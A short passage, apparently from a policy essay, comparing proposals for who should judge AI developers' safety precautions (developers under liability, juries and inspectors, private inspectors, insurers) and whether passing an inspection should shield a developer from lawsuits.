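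The other main disagreement is about who can best judge whether a precaution is worth taking. Weil trusts the developer once it has to pay for the harm, Ramakrishnan relies on juries and independent inspectors, Ball on competing private inspectors, and Trout on insurers. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree more than the table shows. They co-wrote a 2025 paper on regulating frontier AI companies rather than individual models, and both want outsiders to examine how those companies work.

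They disagree about whether passing an inspection should protect a developer from a lawsuit. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it needs that protection as an incentive for developers to take part. If California made inspections compulsory, it wouldn't need to offer developers anything in return, and families could still sue over dangers the inspectors had missed. Drug companies already face a similar combination of compulsory review and lawsuits, as *Wyeth v. Levine* shows.
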